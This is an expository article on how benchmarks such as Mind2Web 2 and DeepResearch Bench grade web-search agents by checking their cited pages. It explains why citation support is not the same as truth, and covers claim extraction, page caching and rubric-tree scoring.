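# Evaluating Web-Search Agents by Their Cited URLs, and the Assumption That Cited Pages Are True

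## What search agents do and what a citation can show

A search agent is an AI system that plans web searches, reads web pages and writes an answer with links to pages meant to support it. People use search agents to compare products, collect scattered facts and write background reports. Researchers who build benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a method for scoring the answers) often grade agents by checking whether each cited page contains what the answer takes from it. If it does, the claim counts in the agent's favour, and many benchmarks treat it as correct. Treating the claim as correct relies on the truthful-source assumption, which is that the cited pages are true.

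### From question to cited answer

A search engine takes a query and returns a ranked list of links. The user opens the pages, compares them and assembles an answer, which can be a lot of work. For *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark from Ohio State University and Amazon AGI, seven people worked through a sample of 30 research tasks by hand and visited 110 pages per task on average.

A chatbot without web access answers directly from a language model, a network that learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, so it has no page to cite. When users ask it for references, it may invent them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* that, in an early test, only 14% of the references ChatGPT suggested were real.

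A search agent uses a language model to control the search. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the process to a loop with three possible actions. The agent can send a query to a search engine, which returns a title, an address and a snippet of text for each of the top results. It can also fetch the text of a page at one of those addresses, or stop and write an answer from the evidence it has gathered. The model chooses each action based on the question and everything it has retrieved so far. Some agents err by relying on the snippets without opening the pages, and others by stopping too early.

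"Deep research" products are long-running search agents. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a task that runs for 5 to 30 minutes and may draw on hundreds of online sources. OpenAI trained the agent on hard browsing problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The agent learned to plan a search, backtrack when a line of inquiry failed and cite particular passages. In the current version, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can edit a proposed plan before the search begins and interrupt the search later, and the finished report includes links so that the user can verify it. Anthropic's system instead uses a lead agent that sends out several sub-agents to search in parallel, with a separate agent for the citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*. The survey *AI for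 Auto-Research* (2026) notes that the underlying cycle of planning, retrieving, reading and writing is much the same across products.

A link at the end of a sentence doesn't show how the sentence was produced. Li and colleagues distinguish systems that retrieve pages and then write from them, systems that write an answer and then search for pages to attach to it, and models that produce references from memory. In a system that searches afterwards, the cited page may fully agree with a claim that the model didn't learn from it. The citation is still evidence about the claim, which may be enough for a reader who wants to check it, but it is only weak evidence about the agent's reasoning.

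### Why an answer key often fails

The older way to grade a question-answering system is with an answer key, a list of correct answers that the evaluators prepare in advance. OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark works this way. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that the benchmark's 1,266 questions are hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to verify. An agent may have to search hundreds of pages to find a name, but the grader only has to compare it with the name in the answer key.

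*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark on the same pattern, required its question writers to make sure that each question had one short answer, that no other answer was plausible and that the answer would not change over time. Much of what people want from a search agent breaks at least one of these rules. One task in *Mind2Web 2* is to find five pieces of furniture on the IKEA website within a budget. Many shopping lists could satisfy the request, and a list that was right when the evaluators wrote the answer key could be wrong a month later if a price had changed or a product was no longer available. *Mind2Web 2* contains 57 tasks that explicitly depend on relative dates or on changeable information such as prices.

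Length is another obstacle. *Mind2Web 2* compared ten systems in 2025, and their average answer length ranged from 160 words for OpenAI's Operator to 3,357 words for Google's Gemini Deep Research. A report that long may contain dozens of statements, and searching it for one expected string leaves the rest unchecked. For this reason, the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that BrowseComp's method does not carry over to the long reports from deep research products.

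*From Simple QA to Deep Research* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deep search, where the agent succeeds by finding one particular fact, from deep research, where there are several acceptable answers and ways to reach them. A grader of deep research therefore has to check correctness without requiring a single model answer. Even simple factual questions can have more than one acceptable answer. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) points out that the same answer can be worded differently, that people disagree about some answers, and that a question can have more than one reading. A grader using a key that lists only some of the acceptable answers will mark the others wrong.

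Answer keys can also leak onto the web, where search agents are especially well placed to find them. When OpenAI tested deep research on GAIA, another benchmark with fixed answers, it found the answers widely available online and had to block several websites.

Answer keys are still useful when a question has one stable answer, because a good key directly tests whether the agent got it right, whichever pages it read. Checking an answer against its own citations requires no key and suits open tasks much better, but it tests whether the cited pages support the answer, not whether the answer is true.

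### Claim, support, truth and credibility

A claim is one checkable statement from an answer. The cited page is the web page at the address the answer gives for the claim. A page supports a claim if it states or clearly implies the claim, whether or not the page is right. A claim is true if it matches the facts, regardless of what any page contains. A source's credibility is how much it deserves belief, given its record, authorship, type or evidence. The support check is the evaluation step of opening a cited page and deciding whether it supports the claim.

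Suppose a user asks an agent about visiting a small museum. The agent replies with four claims and cites one travel blog for all of them. According to the blog, the museum opens at nine and admission is free. The blog has nothing about closing days or parking. In reality, the museum does open at nine, but it charges eight euros, closes on Mondays and has no car park.

| Claim in the answer | Content of the cited blog | The facts | Result |
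|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opens at nine | Opens at nine | Opens at nine | Supported and true |
| Admission is free | Admission is free | Admission costs eight euros | Supported and false |
| The museum closes on Mondays | Nothing on closing days | Closes on Mondays | Unsupported and true |
| The museum has a car park | Nothing on parking | No car park | Unsupported and false |

A perfectly accurate support check passes the opening time and the free admission, because both are on the blog, and fails the Monday closing and the car park. It therefore cannot distinguish the correct opening time from the wrong price, or the Monday closing, which is true but which the agent failed to document, from the car park, which does not exist. An evaluator who adopts the truthful-source assumption will record the free admission as correct, although visitors have to pay.

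The check can even penalise a more accurate answer. If the agent had found the real price elsewhere and written "eight euros" but still linked the blog, its true claim would have failed the check.

A claim from a credible source is more likely to be true, but it can still be false. The museum's own website is a better source on prices than a travel blog, and an agent that prefers it will be right more often. Yet the official page may still show last year's price, and the blog has the opening time right.

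Early systems gave some false answers that their cited sources supported. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Human raters marked both answers as supported.

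Menick and colleagues then measured the gap on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported by the quotation. When raters judged the same answers for truth, seeing the dataset's correct and incorrect answers instead of the quotations, only 22.2% were both truthful and informative. The questions are deliberately awkward, and the published examples of false answers rest on a slogan and a novel rather than on pages with factual errors, so the gap should not be taken as an estimate for everyday use. It is still striking because raters were told to reject any answer they knew was false. Part of the problem was the task itself, since a system that must quote a source cannot support the true answer if no page states that Red Bull does not make wings grow.

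### From WebGPT to agents on the live web

Attribution is the practice of tying each claim to a page that supports it. Evaluators began using it largely to make human graders' work easier. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to operate a text-only browser with commands for searching, following links, scrolling and quoting. The model had to collect quotations as it browsed so that the people comparing its answers could assess their accuracy without doing their own research. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues argued that claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and that it is much easier to judge how well a set of sources supports a claim than whether the claim is true. It is also easier to write unambiguous instructions for judging support, so different graders agree more often.

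In WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues used support from references as a means of getting true answers, not as a substitute for truth. The instructions called for trustworthy references, so someone had to decide what counted as trustworthy, and Nakano and colleagues did not expect everyone to agree with their decisions. They also warned that training a model to satisfy graders could reward it for picking references that graders find convincing, even when those references give a lopsided view of the evidence. WebGPT sometimes quoted very unreliable sources, and in one answer it asserted that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

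*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) separated the two questions. Under its definition, Attributable to Identified Sources, a statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary listener who has the source at hand would agree with the statement when it is prefaced by "According to this source". The listener reads the statement in its context and as of a particular time, since "he died over 15 years ago" means different things in different years.

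Their running example concerns the musician George Harrison. A Wikipedia paragraph gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test, although the paragraph never mentions his age, because a listener can work it out from the two dates. The sentence "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until someone knows who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to. Rashkin and colleagues therefore had annotators work in two stages. They first read the system's output, with any preceding conversation but without the source, and decided whether they could understand it. They then read the source and decided whether it supported everything in the output. If any detail was unsupported, the whole output failed.

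Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude truth from the definition and leave source quality to separate measures. If the paragraph had given the wrong year of birth, the resulting wrong age would have passed.

Bohnet and colleagues turned the definition into a task in which a system receives a question and returns an answer and a pointer to a passage, which in their experiments came from Wikipedia. The system's score is the share of questions for which most raters find the answer attributable to that passage. Scoring requires no answer key, and two different answers can both count if a passage supports each one. The developer or user who reads the passage decides whether to trust it. Bohnet and colleagues also tested a program that predicts the raters' verdicts. They found its predictions accurate enough to be useful during development, but kept human ratings as the final measure.

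*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) applied the same definition to four commercial services that write cited answers (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat), using 1,450 queries for each. Human annotators found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Checking whether citations support their sentences can therefore catch many failures, even without checking whether the cited pages are true.

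By 2025 benchmarks were applying the idea to agents that browse the live web. *Mind2Web 2* uses a program to check whether an answer meets the requirements of its task and whether the cited pages support it. These agents pick their own pages from whatever the search returns. In earlier work, Rashkin and colleagues had assumed that the source was a reference, and that a working system might select its sources for their trustworthiness. Bohnet and colleagues had chosen Wikipedia as the source of every passage in their experiments. When OpenAI launched deep research, it acknowledged that the agent might struggle to distinguish authoritative information from rumours.

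## How an evaluator checks a claim against its cited page

In a support check, a judge compares a claim with its cited page. In current benchmarks, the judge is usually a language model or a program built around one. The steps before this comparison determine which claims and how much of each page the judge receives, and they can change a verdict as much as the judge can.

In a hypothetical example, a user wants a wardrobe for less than $250, and an agent replies, "The Alder wardrobe costs $220," with a link to the store's product page. The prompts and code of *Mind2Web 2* are public, so a reader can trace such a claim from the agent's instructions to the verdict.

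### Asking the agent for links

A support check is impossible if the answer contains no links. *Mind2Web 2* therefore left out systems that could not reliably cite sources. It gave most of the others the same instructions: to search the web instead of answering from memory, to include a link for every claim, and not to ask follow-up questions.

Google's Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that clicks through websites in a browser, sometimes left out citations even when the prompt asked for them, so the researchers adjusted the prompt for each. They told Operator to give every item in a list its own link to a page that directly confirmed it. They told Gemini that when a task already asked for certain links, it still had to cite sources for everything else. The scores therefore describe agents that were explicitly told to cite sources, and someone who asks the same question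 without that instruction may well get fewer links.

Evaluators may also have to convert citations to a common format. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets 100 research tasks for deep research products and for language models with built-in search. The models with built-in search came from several providers, each with its own way of returning citations. Du and colleagues converted these to numbered markers at the end of the relevant sentences, with a list of sources at the end of the report. The position of these models' markers therefore depends partly on the conversion, and later steps may use that position to decide which statement a link is cited for.

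### Turning the answer into claims

*Mind2Web 2* has a separate Python evaluation script for each of its 130 tasks. The script lists the information a good answer should contain. For the wardrobe, this might be a product name, a price and a link. The Extractor, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini), then searches the answer for these items. Its prompt contains the task, the full answer and the list of wanted items.

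The Extractor must copy information from the answer without adding, omitting or inventing anything, and it must return an empty value for any missing item. It may use common sense to understand the answer, but it may take links only from the answer's text. It ignores malformed addresses, except that it may add "http://" to an address that lacks it.

Without these rules, the Extractor, a language model, might recognise the store and fill in a missing link or correct a wrong price, and the agent would get credit for it. In one example from the *Mind2Web 2* instructions for human annotators, the product page shows $220 but the answer gives $230. The Extractor has to return $230 so that the error is still there when the judge opens the page.

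This kind of extraction covers only what the task asked for. If the agent adds that the Alder is the store's best-selling wardrobe, and the task didn't ask about sales, the script doesn't extract the remark and nobody checks it.

Du and colleagues' procedure, FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness), covers the whole report. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lists each separate statement with the URL cited for it. If several statements with the same URL describe exactly the same fact, the model keeps only one. A report that mentions the $220 price in its introduction, in a table and in its conclusion, each time with the same link, therefore gets one test for that price.

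FACT's list contains only statements that have a URL, so an agent can keep a doubtful statement out of the support check by leaving it uncited. *TVIR* (2026), a benchmark for reports that combine text and images, restricts its list further, to facts in the main text with an explicit citation marker. It excludes citations that relate only to figures and mentions of earlier work that have no marker.

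*Mind2Web 2* is more likely to catch a missing link because its script specifies what to look for. One published script concerns a change to a software library. Before any language model judges the answer, a line of ordinary code checks that it contains both an identifier for the change and at least one source URL. If either is missing, the test fails.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at PricewaterhouseCoopers do the extraction without a language model. They have agents write reports in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and links with punctuation. A parser then converts each report into an abstract syntax tree, a structure in which software can find headings, paragraphs and links as separate elements.

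The parser first standardises line endings and spaces, then removes code blocks, because brackets in code can look like citations. It then collects numbered references, footnotes, links attached to words and bare web addresses. A range such as "1 to 3" becomes three separate references. The parser puts the addresses into one list without duplicates, splits the text into sentences and attaches the links to them.

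The parser follows fixed rules, so it always extracts the same pairs of sentence and link from the same report, and it does so without calling a language model. A language model might divide the report differently on a second run. But because the parser works only from the form of the text, it can't filter out opinions that have nothing to check, and it needs a rule to decide which sentences in a paragraph a link belongs to.

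### Which sentences a link covers

Onweller and colleagues use a rule they call backward attribution. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser applies it to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage. They chose this rule because language models often put one reference after several related claims.

*ResearcherBench* (2025), which tests AI research systems on questions at the frontier of science, has a narrower rule for matching claims to sources. A language model extracts every factual claim, cited or not, but records a source only if a citation marker directly follows the claim.

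The choice can decide the result. For example, the agent might write three sentences about the wardrobe, with a single link to the product page after the last one: "The Alder wardrobe costs $220. It is 200 centimetres tall. Delivery is free." The page gives the price and the height but no delivery information.

| Rule | Claims tested against the page | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The link covers all preceding uncited sentences, as in Onweller and colleagues | Price, height and delivery, separately | Two of three supported |
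| The link covers only the claim directly before it, as in *ResearcherBench* | Delivery | Not supported; price and height count as uncited |
| The link covers the passage as a single claim | Price, height and delivery, together | Not supported |

Every row uses the same answer and the same page. Under the first rule, the agent gets credit for two well-documented claims. Under the second, it gets no credit, even though a reader who followed the link would immediately find the price. The third row uses the all-or-nothing standard of Rashkin and colleagues.

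Backward attribution can also be unfair to an agent. If the agent meant the link to support only the delivery terms, and the link went to a page about shipping, the rule would still check the price and the height against that page. Both claims would fail even if they were true, when the fair criticism would be that they have no citation. FACT has a language model pair claims with links. The model can use the meaning of the passage, but the pairing then depends on its interpretation.

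Splitting can also separate a sentence from its context. "It is 200 centimetres tall" doesn't identify the wardrobe. In the procedure that Onweller and colleagues published, the judge receives the sentence without its citation marks, along with the content of the page. The meaning is clear enough if the page is about one product, but if it lists twenty wardrobes, the judge might pass the claim because a different wardrobe is 200 centimetres tall.

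*Mind2Web 2* reduces this risk by having the script insert the extracted items into a full sentence, such as "The Alder wardrobe costs $220," and by giving the judge the task and the complete answer as context.

### Fetching and storing the page

After the answers are collected, the *Mind2Web 2* software extracts their URLs and opens each distinct one in an automated browser. It saves the page's text and screenshots, and the judge uses this cached copy.

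Caching saves time, since loading pages one by one during the evaluation is slow. It also keeps the evidence from changing. If the store raises the Alder's price to $240 one week after the agent answers, a judge that opens the live page will reject a price that was correct when the agent reported it. With a cached copy, the evaluator can repeat the check against the same page months later. This is especially useful in a benchmark with many tasks about current prices and recent events. According to its changelog, *Mind2Web 2* replaced fixed periods with relative ones in several more tasks in October 2025, which made those tasks depend on the date of the search.

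The cached copy shows the page as it was when captured, which may be later than when the agent read it. If a price changed in between, an agent that copied the old price correctly will fail. The researchers say the cache reflects the sources as they were when the answers were generated, but this is true only if the pages are captured soon afterward. The software's instructions recommend caching pages in advance but don't require it. The researchers excluded tasks whose answers change very quickly, such as exchange rates, for which even a prompt capture may be too late.

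The software can use a stored copy of a page only if it can match the cited address to that copy. One page can have several addresses, with or without "www", with a slash at the end, or with extra characters that record where a visitor came from. The developer guide to *Mind2Web 2* describes this matching as complex. If it failed, a correct citation could appear to link to a page that doesn't exist.

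When a link leads to a PDF, the software uses separate tools to extract the text and turn the pages into images, so the judge gets the same two kinds of evidence as it does for an ordinary web page.

Some websites block automated visitors, for example with a login screen or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to tell people from programs. The cache then holds a copy of the login screen or puzzle instead of the cited page. *Mind2Web 2* supplies a tool that flags suspicious captures, so that a person can open the page in a normal browser, log in or solve the puzzle, and replace the faulty copy.

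Onweller and colleagues retry failed requests but have no such repair step. They count a link as not working if its page stays blocked, no longer exists, or takes too long to load. A genuine article behind a paywall can therefore get the same mark as an address the agent made up. The mark also depends on the date of the check, because a page may disappear after the agent has used it. Onweller and colleagues acknowledge that such changes make their results harder to reproduce.

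An evaluator can also reject a true claim because the page hides the supporting text until a visitor clicks on a heading. If the store keeps its delivery terms under a closed "Shipping" tab, the automated capture may miss them, and a true claim about delivery would then fail. *Mind2Web 2* dealt with this mainly by choosing suitable tasks. Testers checked each task beforehand for crucial information that appeared only after a click, a search within the site or a login, and for unstable links, such as those to search results. But the testers could not control which pages the agents would later cite, and human reviewers found a few wrong verdicts caused by collapsed text.

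How much of the page reaches the judge also varies. *Mind2Web 2* shortens the text of very long pages but includes screenshots, which help when a price appears only in an image. Du and colleagues retrieve only text, through a service called Jina Reader, so their judge receives no layout or pictures. Onweller and colleagues can load pages that depend on scripts running in the browser. When checking whether a page is relevant, they cut its content to 5,000 characters, or about 800 words of English. That is usually enough to recognise the topic, but it could easily leave out one price in a long catalogue. They mention no such limit when checking the facts themselves.

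### Comparing the claim with the page

The second tool in *Mind2Web 2*, the Verifier, makes the comparison. It also runs on o4-mini and has two modes. In the simple mode, it checks logic or matching without a web page, for example whether $220 is less than $250.

In the page-based mode, the Verifier receives the claim, the task, the full answer, and the page's URL, text and screenshots. It must decide whether the page fully supports the claim, return a verdict of either "supported" or "not supported", and explain its decision. It may overlook differences in capitalization or minor misspellings, but it must rely mainly on explicit evidence from the page. If a product page shows $220, the Verifier should accept a claim of $220 and reject one of $230.

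The prompt says that if the cited page is entirely irrelevant, invalid or inaccessible, the Verifier must conclude that it does not support the claim. The agent therefore has to supply usable evidence. A claim that cites an invented URL fails, just as it would if the page contradicted the price it stated.

*DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark of everyday search tasks, separates these cases. Its possible verdicts are "support", "conflict" and "unknown". The verdict is "unknown" if the page is missing, garbled or irrelevant, or if it is readable and relevant but doesn't settle the matter. It is "conflict" only if the page contradicts the claim. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to trust the $220 price, because a page showing $230 is evidence against that price and a dead link is not.

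Onweller and colleagues make a similar separation with three yes-or-no checks. The first, Link Works, needs no language model because a program can test whether the URL returns accessible content. In the second, Relevant Content, a language model decides whether the page is on the same topic as the claim. The third, Fact Check, compares the facts, figures and dates in the claim with the page. The claim passes if the page supports them or is consistent with them, and fails if the page contradicts them, lacks them or leaves the matter uncertain. To align the third check with human judgement, the researchers reviewed between 50 and 100 of the model's decisions by hand.

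An answer that gives the Alder's price as $230 would pass the first two checks, since the link opens and the page is about the right wardrobe, but it would fail the third. This pattern shows an evaluator that the agent found a suitable page and misreported it. FACT, like *Mind2Web 2*, gives a single verdict on whether the page's text provides enough evidence for the statement.

Judges also need a rule for claims that the page only partly supports. Suppose the agent writes that the wardrobe "costs $220 and weighs 40 kilograms", and the page gives only the price. The *Mind2Web 2* prompt requires the page to support the whole claim, so the sentence would fail if tested as a single claim, although a script can avoid this by testing price and weight separately. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) has its judge check each piece of information in a sentence, and the wardrobe sentence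 could be rated "partially supported". *DailyReport* counts a statement as supported even if the page contains only part of it, so the same sentence could pass.

When an answer cites several pages for one claim, *Mind2Web 2* requires only one of them to support it. In one case, an agent gave the year 2016 and cited two sources, one with 2016 and the other with 2017. The answer passed despite the disagreement. Liu and colleagues told their human annotators to treat multiple citations as one large web page, and to choose a separate option if the citations contradicted each other. Two pages could also support a claim jointly, with half of the evidence on each. *Mind2Web 2* assumes that a single page can settle each check, and leaves out tasks where that is impossible.

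A smaller share of the checks in *Mind2Web 2* don't depend on the page the agent chose. A script can look up distances and travel times in Google Maps, and for some questions it contains a fixed answer. The script about the software library uses both a fixed answer and a check of the cited page. The task is to identify the first change that added support for the AI model LLaVA. The Verifier compares the identifier in the answer with the correct one, which the script's authors had looked up, and then checks separately that the cited page shows the identifier. An agent that relied on a mistaken page would fail the first test.

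### Where the page's statement becomes a fact

The wardrobe's price has no such safeguard, since it can change at any time and the user didn't ask for a particular wardrobe. The script has only two tests for it. The Verifier compares the $220 in the answer with the cached page, and then, in its simple mode, compares $220 with the $250 budget. If both tests pass, the script records that the agent found a wardrobe within the budget.

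The first test establishes that the page shows $220, and the second treats that figure as the wardrobe's actual price. The script never compares the page with anything outside it, so if the page is out of date and the store charges $260 at checkout, both tests still pass and the user gets a recommendation that is over budget.

The Verifier would reach the same verdict if the agent had taken the figure from an old blog post. Its general instructions cover what a page contains and don't mention who wrote it, when, or what the writer knew.

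*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* restricts its judge to the content of the cited page, even if the judge has outside knowledge that the page is wrong. A language model's knowledge stops at some date, so without this rule, a judge that had learned the Alder's old price of $180 could reject a new price that the agent had reported correctly. But the rule also requires the judge to accept false statements that it could have caught.

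The wording of prompts and labels makes it easy to overlook that a cited page may be wrong. In *Mind2Web 2*, the Verifier's prompt says the check helps establish whether a claim is "accurate or hallucinated". But a price copied faithfully from an outdated page is inaccurate even though the agent didn't hallucinate it. Onweller and colleagues call their comparison with the source "Fact Check" and report the result as factual accuracy. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, the judge records whether a claim is supported under the label "is_factual".

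Liu and colleagues worded the question for their annotators more carefully: "According to the citation(s), is this statement true?" An annotator can answer that by reading the product page, but without the first four words they would have to find out what the store actually charges.

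## How single checks become a score

A list of five pieces of furniture can produce sixteen verdicts, three for each piece and one for the total price, which the evaluator must combine into a score. *Mind2Web 2* combines them in a tree, where failing one requirement can cancel the credit for others. Several other benchmarks count the citations that pass. The same verdicts can give a score of 0 under one method and 0.83 under another.

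### The rubric tree

A rubric tree has the whole task at its root. The root branches into parts of the task, which may branch further, and each leaf is a single check that scores 0 or 1. In *Mind2Web 2*, the average tree has 50 nodes, 34 of them leaves, and the largest has 603. Every node above the leaves gets its score from its children, the nodes directly below it.

A critical child is an essential requirement, so its parent scores 0 unless the child gets a full score. A non-critical child earns partial credit. In the furniture task, the budget is critical, but each piece of furniture is non-critical because a user who asked for five pieces can still use three.

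A parent can also be sequential, meaning that each child depends on the ones before it. The evaluation stops at the first child that fails, and the remaining children earn no credit. For example, if a task asks for a research paper and then for the first author's email address, an agent that finds the wrong paper gets no credit for the email address.

For a node *v*, let *K(v)* be its critical children and *N(v)* its non-critical children. Its score *s(v)* is then:

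$$
s(v)=\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if some } u\in K(v) \text{ has } s(u)<1,\\[4pt]
\dfrac{1}{|N(v)|}\displaystyle\sum_{u\in N(v)} s(u) & \text{if every } u\in K(v) \text{ has } s(u)=1 \text{ and } |N(v)|>0,\\[4pt]
1 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The researchers call this "gate-then-average". The critical children are the gate, and a score of 0.8 on any of them closes it just as a score of 0 would. If the gate is open, the parent's score is the average of its non-critical children's scores, and the critical children add nothing to it. If a parent has only critical children, the last line of the formula gives it a score of 1 when all of them pass.

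Suppose each piece of furniture has three critical checks: it comes from IKEA, it is white, and its price matches the cited page. The agent's desk has the wrong price and its wardrobe is brown, so both score 0, although each passed two of its three checks. The other three pieces pass every check and score 1 each. The task scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.6 if the list is within budget, and 0 if it is over.

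*WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, takes a plain average of its checks instead. The last column below applies that method to the furniture list, counting the budget and the five pieces as six independent checks.

| Pieces that pass | Budget | Gate-then-average | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Met | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Met | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Broken | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Broken | 0 | 0.83 |

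The plain average gives 0.83 to a list that the user can't afford. A rubric designer could prevent this, because *WebArena-Pro* allows one check to be a prerequisite for another. If a prerequisite fails, every check that depends on it fails too. With the budget as a prerequisite for each piece, both methods would give 0.

*Mind2Web 2* allows partial credit only for progress that would be useful to the user. A desk that meets two of three requirements isn't what the user asked for, so it scores 0. Wherever an evaluator can reasonably expect a source, the check on that source must also be critical. A white IKEA desk with the right price but no link therefore scores 0, the same as a desk that doesn't exist. This puts strong pressure on agents to document their answers, but a low score alone doesn't show whether the facts were wrong or the links were missing.

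The benchmark reports two main figures. Partial Completion is the average root score across all tasks. Success Rate is the percentage of tasks with a root score of exactly 1. If an agent scores 1 on one task and 0.6 on another, its Partial Completion is 0.8 and its Success Rate is 50%.

Success Rate is a demanding measure because the trees are large. If an agent had a 97% chance of passing each of 34 leaves, and the leaves were independent, it would pass all of them only about 36% of the time. Real leaves aren't independent, since one wrong page can make several fail, but the calculation helps explain why agents complete far fewer tasks than their partial scores might suggest.

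### Which leaves depend on the cited page

The public script for the software library task, which has 20 leaves, shows where a tree relies on the truthful-source assumption. The agent must identify the change that added support for LLaVA, give its date and authors, and link to each author's profile on GitHub, the site that hosts the library.

| Basis of the check | Leaves | Matter checked |
|---|---|---|
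| Presence in the answer | 7 | An identifier with a source link, a date and five author names |
| Answer key | 6 | The identifier is correct, and each of the five names is on the list of contributors |
| Cited page | 6 | The page shows the identifier, and each profile link leads to a profile page for that author |
| Answer key and cited page | 1 | The date is correct |

An agent that copies the wrong identifier from a mistaken page fails the comparison with the answer key. Because that check is critical and the tree is sequential, the whole answer scores 0. Scoring this part of the task doesn't require assuming that the cited page is true.

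The profile links have no such protection, because the answer key contains the authors' names but not their profile addresses. The Verifier checks whether the linked page is a GitHub profile for the person named, so a fake profile, or the profile of someone else with the same name, could pass.

These profile links affect the score more than the script's comments suggest. Each author has two critical checks (a name is present, and it is on the list) and one non-critical check (the profile link), which a code comment describes as "nice to have but not essential". Under the formula, the critical checks only determine whether an author can score above 0. The score itself is the average of the non-critical checks, and the link is the only one. An author with the right name and a dead profile link therefore scores 0. An answer with the right identifier, the right date, all five names and five dead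 links would get 1 for the change and 0 for the authors, or 0.5 overall, because half the score depends on checks that rely only on the cited pages.

The furniture task depends much more heavily on cited pages because it has no answer key, and the pages the agent chooses are the evidence for each price. So the share of a score that depends on cited pages being true varies by task, and neither Partial Completion nor Success Rate measures that share separately.

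### Results on the tree-based benchmark

*Mind2Web 2* has 130 tasks, 10 of them for development and 120 for testing. Between April and June 2025, the researchers collected answers to the test tasks from ten systems, running each system three times. The 30 tasks that people worked through by hand were among the test tasks, and three people attempted each one. Pass@3 is the percentage of tasks on which at least one of the three attempts was perfect. These are the results for seven of the systems and for the human participants:

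| System | Partial Completion | Success Rate | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.54 | 28% | 40% |
| Grok DeeperSearch | 0.52 | 27% | 40% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.45 | 18% | 30% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.42 | 15% | 26% |
| Grok DeepSearch | 0.40 | 18% | 36% |
| OpenAI Operator | 0.26 | 10% | 17% |
| ChatGPT Search | 0.26 | 6% | 11% |
| Human participants (30 tasks) | 0.79 | 54% | 83% |

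The researchers summarise the best system, OpenAI Deep Research, as reaching 50 to 70% of human performance. It had about 52% of the human Success Rate and 68% of the human Partial Completion, and took less than half the time. The comparison is approximate because the human figures cover only a quarter of the test tasks.

The choice of measure can also change which system ranks higher. Perplexity Deep Research was slightly ahead of Grok DeepSearch on Partial Completion and slightly behind it on Success Rate. Both gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, so the results don't clearly favour either system.

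*Mind2Web 2* has a public leaderboard. Developers submit their agents' answers, and the benchmark's team runs and pays for the evaluation. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) report newer results in *QUEST*, which introduces a family of open deep research models. Their group overlaps with the benchmark's team. Their largest model, QUEST-35B, reached a Success Rate of 30.7%, and a smaller one, QUEST-30B, reached 28.6%. The table lists OpenAI Deep Research at 28.0%, followed by three other open systems: Tongyi DeepResearch at 16.7%, OpenResearcher at 14.8% and DR Tulu at 1.6%.

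QUEST-35B leads OpenAI Deep Research by about three tasks out of 120. In 2025, the OpenAI product's Success Rate had a standard deviation of four percentage points between runs. Its 28.0% also appears to be carried over from 2025, which would make this a comparison between a 2026 model and a product from a year earlier. Xie and colleagues give no Success Rate on this benchmark for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, although they list all three on other benchmarks, so it is hard to tell from these results how well the strongest proprietary systems would do.

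DR Tulu's result is the most surprising because its reports scored 45.5 for quality on DeepResearch Bench, close to OpenAI Deep Research's 47.0. A language model assigns this score by comparing each report with a reference report. Evidently, an agent can write a good report and still fail nearly every task that requires a complete set of facts with working sources.

Later entrants also had access to more information than the first ten systems. The researchers had planned to keep the test scripts private, partly to prevent their use in training agents. *Mind2Web 2* released all of them in October 2025, according to its changelog, so developers can now read exactly which checks an answer must pass. The QUEST developers trained their models on about 8,000 tasks that they generated separately.

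### Counting supported citations

FACT, the procedure that Du and colleagues use in DeepResearch Bench, has no tree. It starts from the list of statements and their URLs and produces two figures. For task *t*, let *n* be the number of distinct statement-URL pairs in the report and *s* the number that the judge finds supported. For a benchmark of *T* tasks:

$$
\text{Citation accuracy}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{s_t}{n_t}
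\qquad\qquad
\text{Effective citations}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t
$$

A report with no such pairs counts as 0 in both.

Because citation accuracy is averaged over tasks, a short report counts as much as a long one. If one report has only one pair, which is supported, and another has 100 pairs, of which 50 are supported, the citation accuracy is 75%, although only 51 of the 101 pairs are supported.

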